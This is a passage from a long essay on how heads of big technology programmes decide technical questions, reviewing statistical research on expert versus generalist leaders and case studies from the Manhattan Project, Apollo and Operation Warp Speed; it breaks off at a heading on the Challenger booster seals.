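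Barish's choice of laser shows how referred expertise can work. His years in particle physics made him less attached than the specialists to a habit of their field and helped him recognise which outside experts he needed, though they did not give him the knowledge to pick the best laser himself. He said that he had learned about politics, not technology, from the collider. He also argued from experience that a bridge-builder can use a strict hierarchy because the design will not change, while physicists keep finding better ideas halfway through construction. He borrowed enough formal project management to keep LIGO on schedule and tried not to interfere more than necessary with the research.

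LIGO also had an advantage the collider lacked. Barish noted that all five directors of the National Science Foundation during the project had been prominent scientists. They could see why gravitational waves might matter, "maybe not in detail", and kept funding the work for more than twenty years before the first detection. Barish was explaining his own success, and the two directors in Collins and Sanders's study were describing their own work. Such accounts are good evidence of how managers think they reach decisions, but not of how often a confident physicist from another field makes the wrong decision about something like the laser.

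## Statistical evidence on expert and generalist leaders

To compare how often different kinds of leader succeed, researchers need many leaders in similar jobs with measured results. Large technology programmes don't provide this, so most statistical research on expert leaders has used hospitals, universities and sports teams, which do. Much of it is by Amanda Goodall of Bayes Business School in London, who thinks employers have gone too far in hiring professional managers.

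### Goodall's theory

Goodall (2012), in *A Theory of Expert Leadership*, argues that organisations perform best under people who have been very good at the core business, meaning the activity that brings in most of the attention and income. A hospital's core business is medicine, so she counts a lifelong hospital administrator as a generalist, however much he knows about health policy. She also expects expert leaders to have spent years in the industry and to be able to manage, so being a good surgeon is not enough to run a hospital. She predicts that an organisation will do best if its head is at least as good at the core work as its best core workers.

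Goodall's first reason is strategic. Someone who has done the work can better tell which opportunities are real and tends to keep a practitioner's priorities. She cites a 2002 study which found that firms spent more on research and development when the chief executive had an advanced science degree, while advanced training in business or law made no difference. This supports her argument less than it seems to, since scientists may spend more on research simply because they like it.

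Experts should also have more credibility with their staff and hire better people, because they can recognise talent and may feel less threatened by it. Goodall cites evidence that head teachers who attended selective universities hire teachers with stronger academic records.

Finally, she expects experts to create better working conditions because they know what their colleagues need and trust them with more freedom. She expects a manager who cannot judge the work to rely on targets and surveillance instead. In Aghion and Tirole's model, however, a well-informed boss overrules specialists more often, which discourages them. Some experts may lead in the first way and others in the second.

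Some support for these mechanisms comes from interviews with 26 heads of universities and business schools. *Why Socrates Should Be in the Boardroom in Research Universities* (Goodall, 2010) reports that credibility was the reason they gave most often for choosing scholars as leaders. It also notes that everyone who stressed credibility had a traditional academic career, and that none of the heads from outside academia made the argument. These answers may reflect the heads' own backgrounds, since people often think that a job requires the qualifications they have.

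### The main studies

Goodall's best-known study, published in 2011, used a magazine's ranking of the top 100 American hospitals in each of three specialities. She looked up the careers of their chief executives and found that hospitals led by doctors scored 8 or 9 points higher on an 80-point quality scale, a difference of about 25 per cent. Goodall gives the 25 per cent as a comparison with the average hospital in the study, but her employer, City, University of London, gives it as a comparison with hospitals led by general managers. The study covered only highly ranked hospitals, so the result may not hold for ordinary ones.

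Goodall and Stoller (2017) report in *The future of clinical leadership* that a review of 18 studies by other researchers supported putting doctors in charge. The review covered doctors on hospital boards and quality committees as well as chief executives.

Goodall studied the presidents of the top 100 universities in a 2004 world ranking. She counted how often other researchers had cited each president's work and adjusted the totals for differences between disciplines. Presidents of the top 50 universities had about two and a half times as many citations as presidents of the other 50. The correlation between presidents' citations and university rank was about 0.34, so citations accounted for roughly 12 per cent of the variation in rank. The pattern held among the 51 American universities but not among the rest.

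She then followed 55 British universities, which had 157 heads between them, through the government's research assessments of 1992, 1996 and 2001. This time she compared a head's citations with later changes in the number of top-rated departments. After she adjusted for the university's income and the head's age and discipline, an extra ten points on her citation scale was associated with three more top-rated departments. Ten points is a large difference, about the gap between the heads of the five most improved universities, who averaged 13.6, and those of the five least improved, who averaged 3.1.

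Success is easy to observe in sport. Goodall, Lawrence Kahn and Andrew Oswald found that outstanding basketball players tended to become more successful coaches about twenty years later. Goodall and Ganna Pogrebna examined almost six decades of Formula 1 racing and found that the most successful team heads were more likely to have started as drivers than as managers, mechanics or engineers with degrees.

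The racing result is a problem for applying the theory to technology. Formula 1 teams design and build their own cars, so an engineer has a good claim to be an expert in the core business, yet the drivers did better. The theory could have explained the opposite result just as easily.

In surveys of 35,000 American and British workers, the strongest predictor of job satisfaction was the competence of the worker's immediate boss, according to City, University of London. Goodall's 2023 book *Credible* puts the effect at double that of earnings. The researchers measured competence by whether the boss could do the worker's job, whether the boss had founded the organisation or risen through it, and how competent the boss seemed to the worker. The third measure is the least convincing, because people who are happy at work may think better of their boss. The study covers immediate supervisors, so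 it is more relevant to the head of a laboratory group than to the head of a programme.

The most ambitious study covers every company in Denmark. City, University of London reports that Goodall and her Danish colleagues used 30 years of data, though Goodall describes 18, and found that return on assets was highest under chief executives with decades of experience in the same industry. Neither the university nor Goodall gives the size of the effect, and her publication list at Bayes Business School, which runs into 2026, includes no paper on the study. The result should carry little weight until the researchers publish one, because others cannot yet check how they separated the chief executive's influence from everything else.

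### Why good hospitals might have doctors in charge

Suppose that leaders make no difference at all to the quality of hospitals. Strong hospitals score 50 and ordinary ones score 30, whoever is in charge. But distinguished doctors prefer to work at strong hospitals, which can also afford to be choosy. Of 20 doctors who run hospitals, 15 run strong ones and 5 run ordinary ones. Of 80 professional managers, 24 run strong hospitals and 56 run ordinary ones. The average scores are then

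Doctors: (15 × 50 + 5 × 30) ÷ 20 = 45

Managers: (24 × 50 + 56 × 30) ÷ 80 = 36

The hospitals led by doctors score 9 points higher, or 25 per cent, which is about what Goodall found. But in this example, an ordinary hospital would gain nothing by replacing its manager with a doctor.

The numbers are invented, but this kind of sorting happens. Goodall cites her own research with colleagues showing that footballers who had played in the top divisions were more likely to manage top-division teams. Goodall and Stoller note that doctors have led the Cleveland Clinic and the Mayo Clinic, two of the most famous American hospitals, since they were founded. The way their founders set them up may explain both their quality and their choice of leaders.

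Goodall acknowledges the difficulty and says that only random assignment of leaders could prove cause and effect. She is less cautious in *A Theory of Expert Leadership*, where she suggests that a leader's expertise may explain about a fifth of an organisation's performance. That estimate draws partly on simple comparisons like the hospital study, so it has the same weakness.

Goodall's study of British universities deals with part of the problem. It measures improvement after the appointment, so a university cannot do well in it just by having been excellent all along. But by Goodall's own account, a governing body first decides to raise research performance and then looks for a scholar. The same governing body would probably find money for new professors too. The university would then improve even if the scholar did nothing useful, and a time lag cannot rule this out.

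The sports studies can better isolate a leader's effect, because coaches change teams and results come in every week. Researchers can compare the same team under different coaches, although an improving club may still attract a famous coach.

### Studies that come closer to cause and effect

Researchers can learn more from events that have little to do with an organisation's performance. *Do CEOs Matter?* (Bennedsen, Pérez-González and Wolfenzon, 2020) examines what happened to Danish firms when their chief executives went into hospital. The firm and its leader stay the same, and only the leader's presence changes. Profits fell, and the effects were larger in industries that depend heavily on skilled people. This is good evidence that leaders matter in such industries, but it does not show which kind of leader is best.

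Acemoglu, He and le Maire (2025), in *Eclipse of Rent Sharing*, compared American and Danish firms before and after a chief executive with a business degree took over from one without. Return on assets rose by 1.6 percentage points in the United States and 1.5 in Denmark. Firms might hire business graduates because they are already in trouble, so the economists repeated the analysis using only cases where the previous chief executive had retired or, in Denmark, died, and found very similar results.

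When a leader dies, the timing of the vacancy is accidental, but the board still chooses the successor. Acemoglu and colleagues therefore tried a second method. They grouped firms by region, industry and size, and used the first appointment of a business graduate in each group to predict when the other firms would appoint one. If firms were copying others in their group, their choices should have depended less on their own prospects.

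These results seem to count against Goodall's argument, since her unpublished Danish study also measures return on assets. But profits rose while workers' earnings fell, and the economists found no faster growth in output or investment. The new chief executives seem to have kept more of the money for shareholders and done little to make the firms more productive. A programme head who cut scientists' pay to save money might lose some of them. A business degree is also weak evidence that a chief executive doesn't know the industry, since he or she may have worked in it for thirty years.

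Other recent work on companies is mixed. *Do generalist CEOs reduce corporate default risk?* (Safiullah, Baghdadi and Goergen, 2025) found that American firms led by generalists were less likely to default, apparently because those firms' returns varied less. The result held in comparisons of the same firms over time. Lower default risk is good for a company, but a leader might achieve it by avoiding the kind of gamble that an urgent technology programme exists to take. By contrast, *Experience Matters?* (Hamori et al., 2015) found signs that experience as a chief executive elsewhere can sometimes make a person worse at the new job.

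Employers seem to value breadth. Kecht, Lizzeri and Saidi (2026), in *Aging at the Very Top*, found that firms now appoint chief executives at older ages and after more varied careers, which they attribute partly to rising demand for generalists. Frederiksen and Kato (2018), in *Human capital and career success*, found that broad experience helped Danish workers reach top management. But employers follow fashions, so their choices are not strong evidence of who leads best. Goodall treats the best universities' choice of scholars as a sign that scholars make better heads, and the same reasoning would make firms' growing preference for generalists a sign that generalists make better chief executives.

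The most serious challenge to the hospital result comes from a reform in Chile that selected the heads of public hospitals by open competition and paid them more. Hospitals adopted the reform at different times, so *Managers and Public Hospital Performance* (Pablo Muñoz and Cristóbal Otero, 2025) could compare those that had adopted it with those that had not yet done so. Deaths in hospital fell by about 8 per cent. The reform mainly replaced doctors who had no management training with people who had studied management.

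The study shows that medical expertise alone can be a poor qualification. This is consistent with Goodall's theory, which requires management ability as well as medical skill, because the Chilean doctors lacked management ability. Some of the improvement may also have come from higher pay.

In 2019, Katharina Janke, Carol Propper and Raffaella Sadun followed chief executives who moved between public hospitals in England and found little evidence that individual chief executives affected performance. English hospital heads have less freedom than American ones, so they may also have less effect. Still, the English result makes it hard to believe that a medical degree in that post improves performance by 25 per cent.

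Nobody has randomly assigned experts and generalists to run hospitals, but Ben Weidmann, David Deming and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned managers to small teams in a laboratory. People who volunteered to manage did worse than people chosen by lottery, partly because they were overconfident. Reasoning ability and skill at allocating resources predicted good management. The tasks were short and needed no specialist training, so the experiment could not test whether expertise in a team's work helps a manager.

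### Evidence from government

In a 2007 paper, the American political scientist David Lewis compared about 600 US federal programmes by whether a political appointee or a career civil servant headed the responsible bureau. He used scores from the Program Assessment Rating Tool, with which George W. Bush's budget office graded programmes on their design, planning, management and results. Programmes under appointees scored lower, by roughly five points out of 100 after he adjusted for other differences between programmes.

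On average, the appointees had more education than the career managers, more management experience outside government and more varied careers, but none of these was associated with better scores. Better scores were associated with having worked in the bureau before and staying longer in the job, both of which were more common among career managers.

Lewis's comparison also has a selection problem, because presidents may send appointees to programmes that are already in trouble or whose purpose they dislike. The White House's own budget officials gave the scores, which could have biased them, although a Republican administration had no obvious reason to mark down its own appointees. The result fits part of Goodall's theory, since it favours long experience of the work. But a career manager who has spent twenty years in a bureau that gives out research grants may never have done any research,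 so Lewis's study cannot show whether scientists would have been better still.

There is less research on political leaders. In 2011, Timothy Besley, José Montalvo and Marta Reynal-Querol used data on more than 1,000 national leaders between 1875 and 2004 to test whether countries grow faster under educated leaders. Voters in a prosperous country may prefer educated candidates, so the economists focused on leaders who left office because of natural death or terminal illness, since these departures had little to do with the economy. Growth tended to fall more when the departing leader was highly educated.

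Nicholas Carnes and Noam Lupu reached the opposite conclusion in 2016. They compared politicians with and without university degrees, using data on national leaders, close elections to the US Congress and random audits of Brazilian local governments. Luck largely decides close elections, so places that narrowly elected a graduate should resemble those that narrowly rejected one. They found that graduates did not preside over more prosperous countries, were no more productive as legislators and were no less corrupt.

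The studies may disagree partly because of their methods. Few leaders die in office, so a few unusual cases could sway the earlier result. Carnes and Lupu used a wider range of tests, and their result seems safer to rely on. Neither study has much bearing on whether a president should understand physics, because both count a literature degree as education. Truman would count as uneducated in either study, but we can learn very little from that about how he handled the atomic bomb or the nuclear navy.

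### From hospitals to one-off programmes

A hospital does broadly the same work every year, so someone who has done it well for twenty years knows what good work looks like. But an urgent technology programme attempts something for the first time, so even the nearest experts may know only parts of the job.

A programme's core business can also be hard to identify. Groves was an expert leader if the Manhattan Project's business was building factories, but not if it was physics. Goodall concedes that expertise may matter less in organisations with several different outputs. She also mentions the fear that expert leaders will favour their own discipline, which she says is why the London School of Economics did not appoint its own academics as director. A programme head has to choose between the plans of physicists, chemists and engineers, and such favouritism could lead to the wrong choice.

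Her theory also assumes that one person holds most of the power. In many programmes the head and the technical director share it, and a good partnership may provide the knowledge that neither has alone. Studies that record only the chief executive's background will miss this.

The research cannot realistically be repeated on programmes themselves. If expert heads succeeded 60 per cent of the time and generalists 50 per cent, the difference would be well worth knowing about. But a researcher would need almost 400 programmes under each kind of head to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting it at the usual level of statistical significance. There have been perhaps a few dozen programmes in total, and they differ in almost every other way. With so few cases, it is easy to cite Rickover in favour of technically trained heads or the Super Collider against them.

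The case for expertise is strongest for leaders who supervise scientists directly. Goodall cites a 1967 study of research teams in which the leader's technical ability predicted the scientists' creative performance better than the leader's skill at motivating them or how much freedom they had. This finding should apply to technical directors and group leaders in a large programme, because they do much the same job as the leaders in that study.

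Lewis's results favour choosing programme heads with long experience of similar organisations over those with an impressive general record. The Chilean results are evidence against promoting a distinguished specialist who has never learned to manage. The Economics Observatory likewise reports that, in many countries, firms with better management practices are more productive and profitable. None of these studies shows that a programme head has to be among the programme's best scientists. They also measure overall performance, which could hide the value of expertise in the few decisions where a head needs it most, such as which of several untested methods to fund.

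## Choosing technical routes when the experts disagree

In Chicago, Leslie Groves had been shocked to learn that the physicists' estimate of how much material a bomb would need was accurate only to within a factor of ten. This uncertainty affected every factory he might build, whatever method it used. In *Groves on Making the Bomb*, he recalls that he questioned the physicists at length and decided that nobody could give a better estimate. The uncertainty lasted until shortly before the first test in July 1945.

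Groves also had to choose the method. The blogger Winter quotes a passage from Groves's memoir in which James Conant reports the prevailing opinion that five methods were equally likely to succeed. Individual experts disagreed widely. Bayesian Investor's *Book review* of the same memoir mentions that one was 99 per cent confident in the leading method of making plutonium, while another gave it a 1 per cent chance. Averaging the two estimates would not help a leader. At least one expert was badly wrong, unless they were answering different questions, such as whether the method could work at all and whether it could work before the war ended.

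### Four ways to make bomb material

A bomb needed either highly enriched uranium-235 or plutonium, an element that hardly exists in nature. The two main isotopes of uranium behave almost identically in chemical reactions, so engineers had to separate them by weight, which differs by little more than 1 per cent.

The electromagnetic method, which Ernest Lawrence developed at Berkeley, fires charged uranium atoms through a magnetic field. The field bends their paths, and the heavier atoms follow a curve about 0.6 per cent wider, so a collector in the right place catches mostly uranium-235. Physicists had already separated tiny samples in this way. But each machine produced very little, and the Y-12 plant at Oak Ridge eventually had more than a thousand of them.

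Gaseous diffusion starts with uranium hexafluoride, a corrosive gas. Pumps push it against a barrier full of microscopic holes, and, as the Department of Energy's *Gaseous Diffusion* explains, the lighter molecules pass through a little more readily. A molecule containing uranium-235 weighs 349 units and one containing uranium-238 weighs 352. Speed varies with the inverse square root of weight, so the most that one barrier can do is to multiply the ratio of light to heavy uranium by

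√(352 ÷ 349) = 1.0043

Enriching natural uranium to 90 per cent uranium-235 means raising the ratio of uranium-235 to uranium-238 about 1,240-fold, which would take about 1,660 perfect stages in a row. Trial stages at Columbia University performed worse than the theory predicted, and the engineers expected to need about 4,600. They also needed acres of barrier material that nobody knew how to make.

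Thermal diffusion was simpler. Liquid uranium hexafluoride fills a narrow gap between a hot pipe and a cooler one around it, and the lighter isotope tends to move towards the hot wall and rise. The method used enormous amounts of steam and enriched the uranium only slightly.

The plutonium route avoided separating isotopes. Inside a reactor, uranium-238 absorbs neutrons and turns into plutonium over several days. Chemists can then extract the plutonium because it is a different element. Groves says he had no experimental proof of the process until 2 December 1942, weeks after he and his colleagues had decided to go ahead with it at full speed.

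In May 1942, Conant had argued for building several kinds of plant. Richard Hewlett and Oscar Anderson, the project's official historians, describe his reasoning in *The New World* (1962). He thought pursuing every method would cost about $500 million. But nobody could say which method would be quickest, and if the bomb could decide the war and the Germans were also working on it, a three-month delay might be fatal.

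That autumn Groves asked a committee under Warren Lewis, a chemical engineer from MIT, to compare the methods. The committee preferred gaseous diffusion for separating uranium isotopes and thought poorly of the electromagnetic method. In December the project's leaders approved full-scale plants for diffusion and plutonium and a smaller electromagnetic plant. They had already dropped the centrifuge, another separation method.

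The committee's ranking did not hold up well. *The Manhattan Project* describes how, in late summer 1943, with no usable barrier, the leaders decided that the gaseous diffusion plant would enrich uranium only to about 50 per cent and that Y-12, the electromagnetic plant, would finish the enrichment. They also doubled Y-12's capacity. In 1944 Oppenheimer suggested enriching the uranium slightly by thermal diffusion, which the Navy had been developing separately, before feeding it into the other plants. According to the Department of Energy, a 1943 review had concluded that thermal diffusion could not replace gaseous diffusion. Groves saw that it could help without replacing it. An electromagnetic machine collects uranium-235 roughly in proportion to the amount in its feed, so raising the feed from 0.72 to 0.86 per cent increases output by about a fifth.

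By the spring of 1945 the three methods, which had at first looked like rivals, were working as parts of one production line, with the electromagnetic machines doing the last step. Groves could not have combined them if he had cancelled everything except the committee's favourite.

### The diffusion barrier

Groves still had to get a barrier for the diffusion plant, known as K-25, and the two scientists in charge of the problem gave him little help. Harold Urey, who ran the laboratory at Columbia, had won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry for discovering heavy hydrogen. John Dunning, a physicist, led the diffusion work under him. In a 1965 interview published by the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, Groves says that Urey advised him to abandon gaseous diffusion after the project had spent perhaps a couple of hundred million dollars on it, but that Dunning was so optimistic that "you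 couldn't believe what he said". On Groves's first visit, the laboratory promised him a barrier in two weeks. It kept repeating that estimate for the roughly two years the work took.

Urey says in the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Harold Urey's Interview* that he doubted the method from the start. When the British wanted samples of a working barrier, he asked Dunning's group, but nobody could produce a square centimetre. He tried to hand the job to Dunning, and came to think the Army wanted a Nobel laureate in charge to take the blame if the project failed.

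By the autumn of 1943 there were two candidates for the K-25 barrier. Columbia's was a fine sheet of electroplated nickel, and workers were already fitting out a factory in Decatur, Illinois, to make it. Percival Keith, the engineer in charge of designing K-25, thought it was too fragile. One of his staff, Clarence Johnson, had made a promising alternative from nickel powder, using ideas from Bell Laboratories and Union Carbide. In November, Groves decided to develop both.

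He also brought in British experts who, according to Hewlett and Anderson, thought that the new barrier was potentially better but that Keith would need something like a miracle to meet his schedule. Urey objected to abandoning years of research so late in the war.

Groves chose the new barrier at Decatur on 16 January 1944. In the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Percival Keith's Interview*, Keith recalls telling him that they had to scrap the existing "lace curtain" barrier. Urey argued against scrapping it, and George Felbeck of Union Carbide was undecided. Groves finally told Keith that if he had to have the new barrier, they would have it. They expected to throw away as much as $11 million of construction, but within weeks Keith's staff found that most of the machines could make the new barrier too.

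Groves could not have calculated how either barrier would perform, but he did not need to, because both sides already agreed on what a barrier had to do. They disagreed about whether a factory could make acres of it and whether it would survive in the plant. Keith had spent his career on industrial processes, whereas Urey himself said in 1965 that the Columbia scientists were "not particularly adapted to that engineering type of development". Groves also had to compare the consequences of two possible mistakes. The Department of Energy's *K-25 Gaseous Diffusion Process Building* puts the cost of the whole plant at $500 million. The $11 million was about 2 per cent of that, and the plant would have been useless without a working barrier.

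This makes the decision look easier than it was. Keith admitted that he relied partly on intuition and did not know whether the plant would ever run dependably. In early tests only about 5 per cent of the new barrier samples were good enough, and by April the figure was still only 45 per cent. Keith's account also supports his own judgement, while Urey said he did not remember the dispute the way the official history describes it. Urey gave most of the credit for the barrier to Foster Nix of Bell Laboratories and to Felbeck.

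Urey's doubts may also have been useful. James Stowers, the Army officer who oversaw K-25 from New York, told an interviewer for the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History that it was good for the project to have a sceptic. Groves seems to have treated the pessimist and the optimist much the same way, discounting their forecasts but still looking at the problems they pointed out.

### The arithmetic of parallel routes

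If each of three routes has a 50 per cent chance of working, and their chances are independent, the chance that at least one works is

1 − (0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5) = 0.875

or 87.5 per cent. The second route adds 25 percentage points and the third adds 12.5. A fourth would add only about 6, so even a rich government should stop somewhere.

The gain disappears if all the routes would fail for the same reason. If one unknown fact decides whether any of them works, three routes have the same 50 per cent chance as one. Most real programmes are somewhere in between. Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance of a problem that would defeat all three routes, and that each route otherwise has a 62.5 per cent chance. Any single route still has a 50 per cent chance, but the chance that at least one works is

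0.8 × (1 − 0.375³) = 0.76

A leader who is told about three routes should therefore ask what could stop all of them at once. For Groves, one such risk was that a bomb would need ten times as much material as the physicists expected, which would have made all his plants too small. The barrier problem, by contrast, threatened only gaseous diffusion.

The calculation also treats each route as a complete success or a complete failure. But the uranium plants each partly succeeded, and by combining their results Groves got more from them than the formula implies.

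Whether a second route is worth its price depends on what time is worth. Let q be the chance that the first route fails, and D the number of months the leader would lose by waiting for it to fail before starting the second. V is the value of a month and C the cost of the second route. If the first route fails, the leader has to pay C anyway, so the money is wasted only if the first route works. Assuming the second route would work, it is worth starting both at once when

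q × D × V > (1 − q) × C

K-25 cost about $500 million and took about 20 months to build. With those figures and an even chance that the first route fails, starting both at once is worthwhile if saving a month is worth more than $25 million. If the first route has only a 10 per cent chance of failing, saving a month has to be worth more than $225 million, about what the United States was spending on the war each day in 1944. Even then, a second route was worth building if getting the bomb a month sooner would shorten the war by about a day.

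Scientists and engineers can estimate q and D, at least roughly. The value of a month depended on the state of the war and on what Roosevelt meant to do with the bomb, so he had to judge it rather than the physicists. Besides needing money, the routes competed for the same engineers, electricity and metals.

Leaders can often avoid paying for every route in full. In *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Economics of Parallel Research and Development Efforts* (1961), the economist Richard Nelson argued for running several approaches through the cheap early stages and dropping the weaker ones as evidence arrives. This works well if early tests are informative and most of the cost comes later. Groves did this with smaller choices, such as how to cool the reactors, but he could not do it with K-25, which was a third complete before anyone had solved the barrier problem, according to Voices of the Manhattan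 Project.

### The spare tubes at Hanford

The plutonium reactors at Hanford, in Washington State, nearly failed because of something nobody had included in the design calculations. Groves had hired the chemical company DuPont to design and build them, which angered many of the Chicago scientists. Winter quotes Groves recalling that some of them offered to design and build the plant themselves if he gave them fifty to a hundred junior engineers and draftsmen. The construction force later reached 45,000 workers.

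A team under the physicist Eugene Wigner had designed a large block of graphite with about 1,500 horizontal tubes, which would hold uranium slugs cooled by flowing river water. The tubes formed a rough circle, leaving the corners of the block unused. George Graves, a DuPont engineer, insisted on adding tubes in the corners, which brought the total to 2,004. By the physicists' calculations, 1,500 tubes were enough, and many of them thought DuPont's caution was wasting time and money.

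The first reactor started up shortly after midnight on 27 September 1944. It reached 9 of its planned 250 megawatts, then began to lose power. The operators pulled out the control rods to compensate, but by that evening the chain reaction had stopped. Early the next morning they restarted it, and the power rose and fell as before.

John Wheeler, a physicist working for DuPont, realised that the recovery pointed to a radioactive substance that absorbed neutrons and gradually decayed, since a water leak would not stop by itself overnight. From the timing, he and Enrico Fermi identified xenon-135. About six of every hundred fissions lead to a nucleus of iodine-135. Half of the iodine turns into xenon-135 in under seven hours, and half of the xenon then decays in about nine hours, unless it absorbs neutrons first. Xenon-135 absorbs slow neutrons very readily, with a cross-section of more than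 two million barns, compared with less than 600 for fission in uranium-235.

Earlier reactors had made xenon too, but they ran at such low power that most of it decayed before it could absorb a neutron. The Hanford reactor produced far more neutrons, and the xenon absorbed enough of them to stop the chain reaction.

The loss had an upper limit. When a xenon-135 nucleus absorbs a neutron, it becomes xenon-136, which absorbs very few. A hundred fissions release about 240 neutrons but produce only about six xenon-135 nuclei, so xenon can take only about six of those neutrons. The reactor therefore needed only a slightly larger reserve of neutrons, which the extra tubes provided because a smaller share of neutrons escapes from a larger reactor. The reactor reached full power early in 1945 with uranium in the corner tubes. If it had been built with only 1,500 tubes, the operators would have had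 to run it at much lower power or wait for it to be rebuilt.

Engineering judgement made the repair possible, but it took nuclear physics to identify the fault. Graves had left a margin for whatever might go wrong, without predicting the xenon. He had what Collins and Evans call referred expertise, from an industry in which new plants seldom behave exactly as calculated. Wheeler, whom the popular story of wise engineers and careless physicists leaves out, had a more specific concern. In his memoir *Geons, Black Holes, and Quantum Foam* (1998), he recalls worrying well before the start-up that some fission product might poison the reactor.

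DuPont was building three reactors, which protected the programme against a fire or a broken pump at one of them. But they shared the same basic design, so xenon would have stopped all three without the spare space inside each reactor. Groves helped by giving control of the design to an organisation used to leaving such space, and by not overruling it when eminent scientists complained about the delay.

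### One route to the Moon

Apollo's leaders could pay for rival studies, but not for two complete Moon-landing systems. NASA took more than 4 per cent of federal spending at its peak in 1966, and a second system would have needed its own spacecraft, tests and trained crews. Speed also mattered less than it had in 1944. Kennedy had promised a landing by the end of the decade, and landing a few months earlier would have made little difference.

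NASA considered three main options. In direct ascent, an enormous new rocket called Nova would send one spacecraft to the Moon, and the whole craft would land and fly home. In Earth-orbit rendezvous, two or more smaller rockets would launch the spacecraft's parts or fuel separately, and the crew would assemble or fuel it in Earth orbit before making the same kind of landing. In lunar-orbit rendezvous, one rocket would send two linked craft into orbit around the Moon. Two astronauts would go down in a small lander and then have to find their way back to the main ship, which would stay in orbit with the heat shield and the fuel for the journey home.

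Lunar-orbit rendezvous saves weight because rockets have to carry their own propellant. With engines like Apollo's, a tonne of equipment that goes down to the surface and returns to lunar orbit needs about two and a half tonnes of propellant. Every tonne left in orbit saves those two and a half tonnes, and also the much larger amount of propellant needed to send them from Earth.

The danger was just as easy to see. In 1961 nobody had brought two spacecraft together, even in Earth orbit. If the lander failed to meet the main ship above the Moon, its crew would die.

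John Houbolt, an engineer at NASA's Langley centre in Virginia, did not invent lunar-orbit rendezvous but became its most persistent advocate. James Hansen's history *Enchanted Rendezvous* (1995) describes a briefing in December 1960 at which Max Faget, one of NASA's leading spacecraft designers, said that Houbolt's figures lied. Houbolt's early estimates of the lander's weight were indeed far too low. In November 1961 Houbolt bypassed his superiors and wrote to Robert Seamans, who ran the agency day to day. He described himself as a voice in the wilderness and asked whether NASA wanted to get to the Moon or not. Seamans could have disciplined him, but instead had his staff look at the idea seriously.

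NASA gained time by choosing the Saturn V rocket, which suited either kind of rendezvous. Over the next six months Joseph Shea, a systems engineer at headquarters, made the agency's centres compare the options using the same assumptions. The spacecraft designers in Houston changed their minds first. Wernher von Braun's rocket centre in Alabama still favoured Earth-orbit rendezvous, which would have given it more rockets to build and more of the work in orbit.

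On 7 June 1962, after his staff had spent hours presenting the case for Earth-orbit rendezvous, von Braun surprised them by choosing lunar orbit. He said it offered the best chance of success within the decade. It also allowed the designers of the lander and the main ship to work separately, since the lander would never have to survive re-entry and the main ship would never have to land on the Moon. An outsider could learn a lot from this change of position because, in the economists' model of biased advice, an adviser is most convincing when he argues against his own interests. Von Braun's choice was only partly against his interests, since his centre could hope for other work in return.

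Jerome Wiesner, Kennedy's science adviser and an electrical engineer from MIT, was not convinced by NASA's choice. He and his advisory panel thought NASA had underestimated the risk to the crew and rejected the alternatives too quickly. They wanted it to reconsider a direct flight with two astronauts instead of three. When Kennedy visited von Braun's centre in September 1962, Wiesner argued with von Braun and James Webb in front of Kennedy and within sight of reporters.

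Webb could not have worked out the answer himself. He ordered further studies of the two-man flight, which did not change the conclusion. According to *Chariots for Apollo* (1979), NASA's history of the spacecraft, he then wrote to Wiesner in late October that he intended to go ahead and announce the company that would build the lander. Wiesner could take the matter to the president if he still objected. Kennedy was dealing with the Cuban missile crisis and left the decision to NASA, which announced the contract on 7 November.

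Webb had good reasons to trust his own side. The people who would have to build and fly the system had started out divided and reached agreement after detailed comparisons. Wiesner's panel was more independent, but it would not have to make its preferred option work. Webb also knew that NASA could not order a lander while the argument continued. His knowledge of Washington helped him judge that Kennedy was unlikely to overrule the whole agency on an engineering question.

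Lunar-orbit rendezvous worked on all six Moon landings. Wiesner's fears did not come true, but the other options might also have worked. The method also helped in 1970, when an oxygen tank exploded on Apollo 13 and the crew used the lander as a lifeboat.

### Warp Speed's six vaccines

Operation Warp Speed could afford to fund several routes and had a strong reason to do so. In January 2021 COVID-19 was killing about 3,000 Americans a day, so even a few weeks' delay would mean many more deaths. Moncef Slaoui, the programme's scientific head, was an expert in vaccines, unlike Groves in physics or Webb in rockets, but he did not try to pick the winner either. Slaoui and Matthew Hepburn, an Army doctor on the programme, explained the strategy in *Developing Safe and Effective Covid Vaccines* (2020). The programme looked for candidates that could begin large trials within months and that companies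 could make in quantity, and planned to back two of each type. If one company failed, another would be using similar technology, and if a whole type failed, there would be others.

They ended up with six main candidates of three types. Messenger RNA vaccines give cells temporary instructions for making a piece of the virus. Viral-vector vaccines deliver similar instructions inside a harmless virus. Protein vaccines contain the piece itself, along with an ingredient that strengthens the immune response.

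| Type | Developer | Result in the United States |
|---|---|---|
| Messenger RNA | Pfizer and BioNTech | About 95 per cent efficacy; emergency authorisation on 11 December 2020 |
| Messenger RNA | Moderna | About 94 per cent efficacy; emergency authorisation on 18 December 2020 |
| Viral vector | Johnson & Johnson | About 66 per cent efficacy worldwide; authorisation in February 2021, with limits from 2022 because of rare blood clots |
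| Viral vector | AstraZeneca and Oxford University | About 75 per cent efficacy in the American trial; no US authorisation, but wide use elsewhere |
| Protein | Novavax | About 90 per cent efficacy; authorisation in July 2022, after manufacturing delays |
| Protein | Sanofi and GSK | Weak early results in older people, partly because of a dosing error; no US authorisation |

The government paid for factories and doses before the trials had finished, accepting that it might have to throw some of the vaccine away. Pfizer took no federal money for development, but it had a $1.95 billion order for its first 100 million doses. It would probably have produced its vaccine without Warp Speed, so the fastest result can't be credited entirely to the programme.

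A more cautious leader might have backed the method with the best record. Doctors had used protein vaccines for decades, including against hepatitis B, whereas no regulator had fully approved a messenger RNA vaccine. The new method proved faster and at least as effective, and the protein vaccines came last. They were delayed largely by manufacturing and dosing problems, which comparing the scientific promise of each vaccine type would not have revealed.

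The six vaccines were less independent than they look in the table. All of them taught the immune system to recognise the spike protein, which the virus uses to enter cells. Researchers had good reasons to target the spike, based on their work on related coronaviruses, but if immunity to it had failed to protect people, all six vaccines would probably have failed.

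## Deciding whether a system is ready and safe to proceed

Moncef Slaoui could not decide that a vaccine was ready until the Food and Drug Administration, the American medicines regulator, had examined results from trials in tens of thousands of people. Most technology programmes have no outside regulator with that power, so someone inside the programme has to declare the system ready, often after announcing a date. That person rarely has time to check the engineering, but can try to find out which serious faults the engineers know about and whether anyone who understands those faults wants to wait.

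NASA's leaders did not find this out on 27 January 1986, the night before the space shuttle Challenger launched. The shuttle broke up 73 seconds into its flight, killing all seven people on board.

### The booster seals

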